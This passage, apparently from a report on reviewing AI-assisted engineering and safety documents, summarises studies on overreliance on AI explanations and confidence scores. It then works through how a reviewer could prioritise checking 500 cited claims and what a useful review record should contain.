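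Other experiments found that explanations raised confidence more than accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after people read explanations, but accuracy did not improve.

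Confidence scores can have a similar effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people, whose confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was very certain and 5.6 when it was not. Their confidence differed only about half as much between correct and incorrect advice, so the AI's certainty seems to have affected them more than whether it was right.

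Most of these participants were members of the public answering general questions. Engineers know their subject and have more to lose, so they may check more carefully, but they can have similar difficulties. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), practitioners at Westermo tried LLM reports on failed software tests. They found the confidence values hard to interpret, and plausible but wrong conclusions could mislead them. They valued the reports for pointing to relevant log entries, even when they rejected the diagnosis.

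*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed code change. They accepted wrong changes more often when the code was complex. Labelling the change as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect.

In another experiment, the label did influence some people, though most ignored it. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. LLMs had written all the fixes, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one of each pair. Some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few said the label was the reason.

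Clients and regulators have good reasons to want to know about AI use, but these results suggest that disclosure alone will not make reviewers find more errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that labeling a change as AI-generated does not verify it, and that reviewers may stop noticing the labels when nearly every change has one.

People are not always easily misled, however. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from AI. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to correct a mistake with the AI's help. Starting with their own answer may have protected them. A safety reviewer could likewise estimate the most important values before opening the draft. This has a limit, because teams whose wrong answer matched one AI's answer failed to take correct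 advice in 64.5% of cases.

### Checking 500 claims

Time is another reason why an approval may mean little. Suppose a safety report contains 500 cited claims, and a reviewer needs three minutes to open each source, find the passage and compare it with the claim:

500 × 3 minutes = 1,500 minutes = 25 hours

That is just over three working days. Three minutes is usually enough to check whether the passage supports the claim, but often not enough to tell whether the source applies to this design or whether the claim is true.

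A reviewer with only two hours can check 40 claims. If ten of the 500 are wrong and the reviewer picks the 40 at random, they have a 43% chance of missing all ten. The approval entry would look the same as one made after 25 hours of work.

The reviewer can use the time better by sorting the claims first. In this invented plan, 60 claims affect safety directly, 300 are values copied from other documents, and 140 are less important statements. The reviewer also has a separate list of 60 requirements the report must meet.

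| Task | Items for the reviewer | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source of every safety-critical claim and check that it applies | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Examine the mismatches after software has compared all 300 copied values | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| Check a random sample of the other 140 claims | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| Find where the report meets each requirement | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | | 19 |

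This takes six hours less than checking every citation, allows more than three times as long for each safety-critical claim, and includes a search for omissions. It leaves 100 of the less important claims unchecked, which may be reasonable, but anyone who relies on the approval should know about it.

### What a useful review record contains

A useful record lists the claims the reviewer checked, the method, what the reviewer compared them with and what they found. It also gives the reviewer's name, the date and the version of the document. The following extract uses errors from earlier cases, with invented outcomes:

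| Claim or requirement | Method | Checked against | Finding and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint efficiency is 1.0 | Read the planned radiography for this seam | Inspection plan | Spot radiography only. Changed to 0.85 and recalculated the wall |
| Leak limit is 10,500 cm³/s | Compared the value and unit | Containment design document | Document gives 5,500. Corrected |
| The firm validates its process before distribution | Looked for the validation report | 21 CFR 211.100 | No report exists. Distribution stopped |
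| 100 less important statements | None | None | Not checked |

A later reviewer can repeat the first three checks or disagree with them. If someone finds that the inspection plan was out of date, the firm can search for every check that relied on it. The last row shows the next reviewer where to look first. A signature provides none of this information, but it is still needed to show who takes responsibility. The record also helps show whether the checker was independent of the person who produced the work, as US nuclear rules require for design verification.

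The main objection is the time that entries take to write. At a minute each, recording all 500 checks would add more than eight hours to the 25. The sorted plan has only 200 entries, which would take three hours and 20 minutes. Software can reduce this by filling in the claim, the document version and the source that the reviewer opened. If the reviewer then needs only 15 seconds to add the method and finding, the 200 entries take 50 minutes. The record should also stay short. The practitioners at Westermo considered detailed reasoning and internal tool information unnecessary or confusing, and a safety reviewer with hundreds of entries to read would probably agree.

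Firms may also worry that a detailed record will be used against them after an accident, especially if it lists claims that nobody checked. This concern is serious, but keeping no record is risky too. North Carolina expects engineers to keep records that demonstrate responsible charge, and an engineer with only a signature as evidence would struggle to show PEGNL's complaints committee which checks they had made.

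A tired reviewer can also fill in 200 entries without checking anything, so the record could become another self-report, this time by a person. This is harder to do if reviewers must enter the value they found in the source instead of ticking a box. For the leak limit, the reviewer would enter 5,500 without seeing the draft's 10,500 on the same screen, and software would compare the two. The firm can also plant a few known errors in drafts, as the GKN team suggested, and remove them before release.
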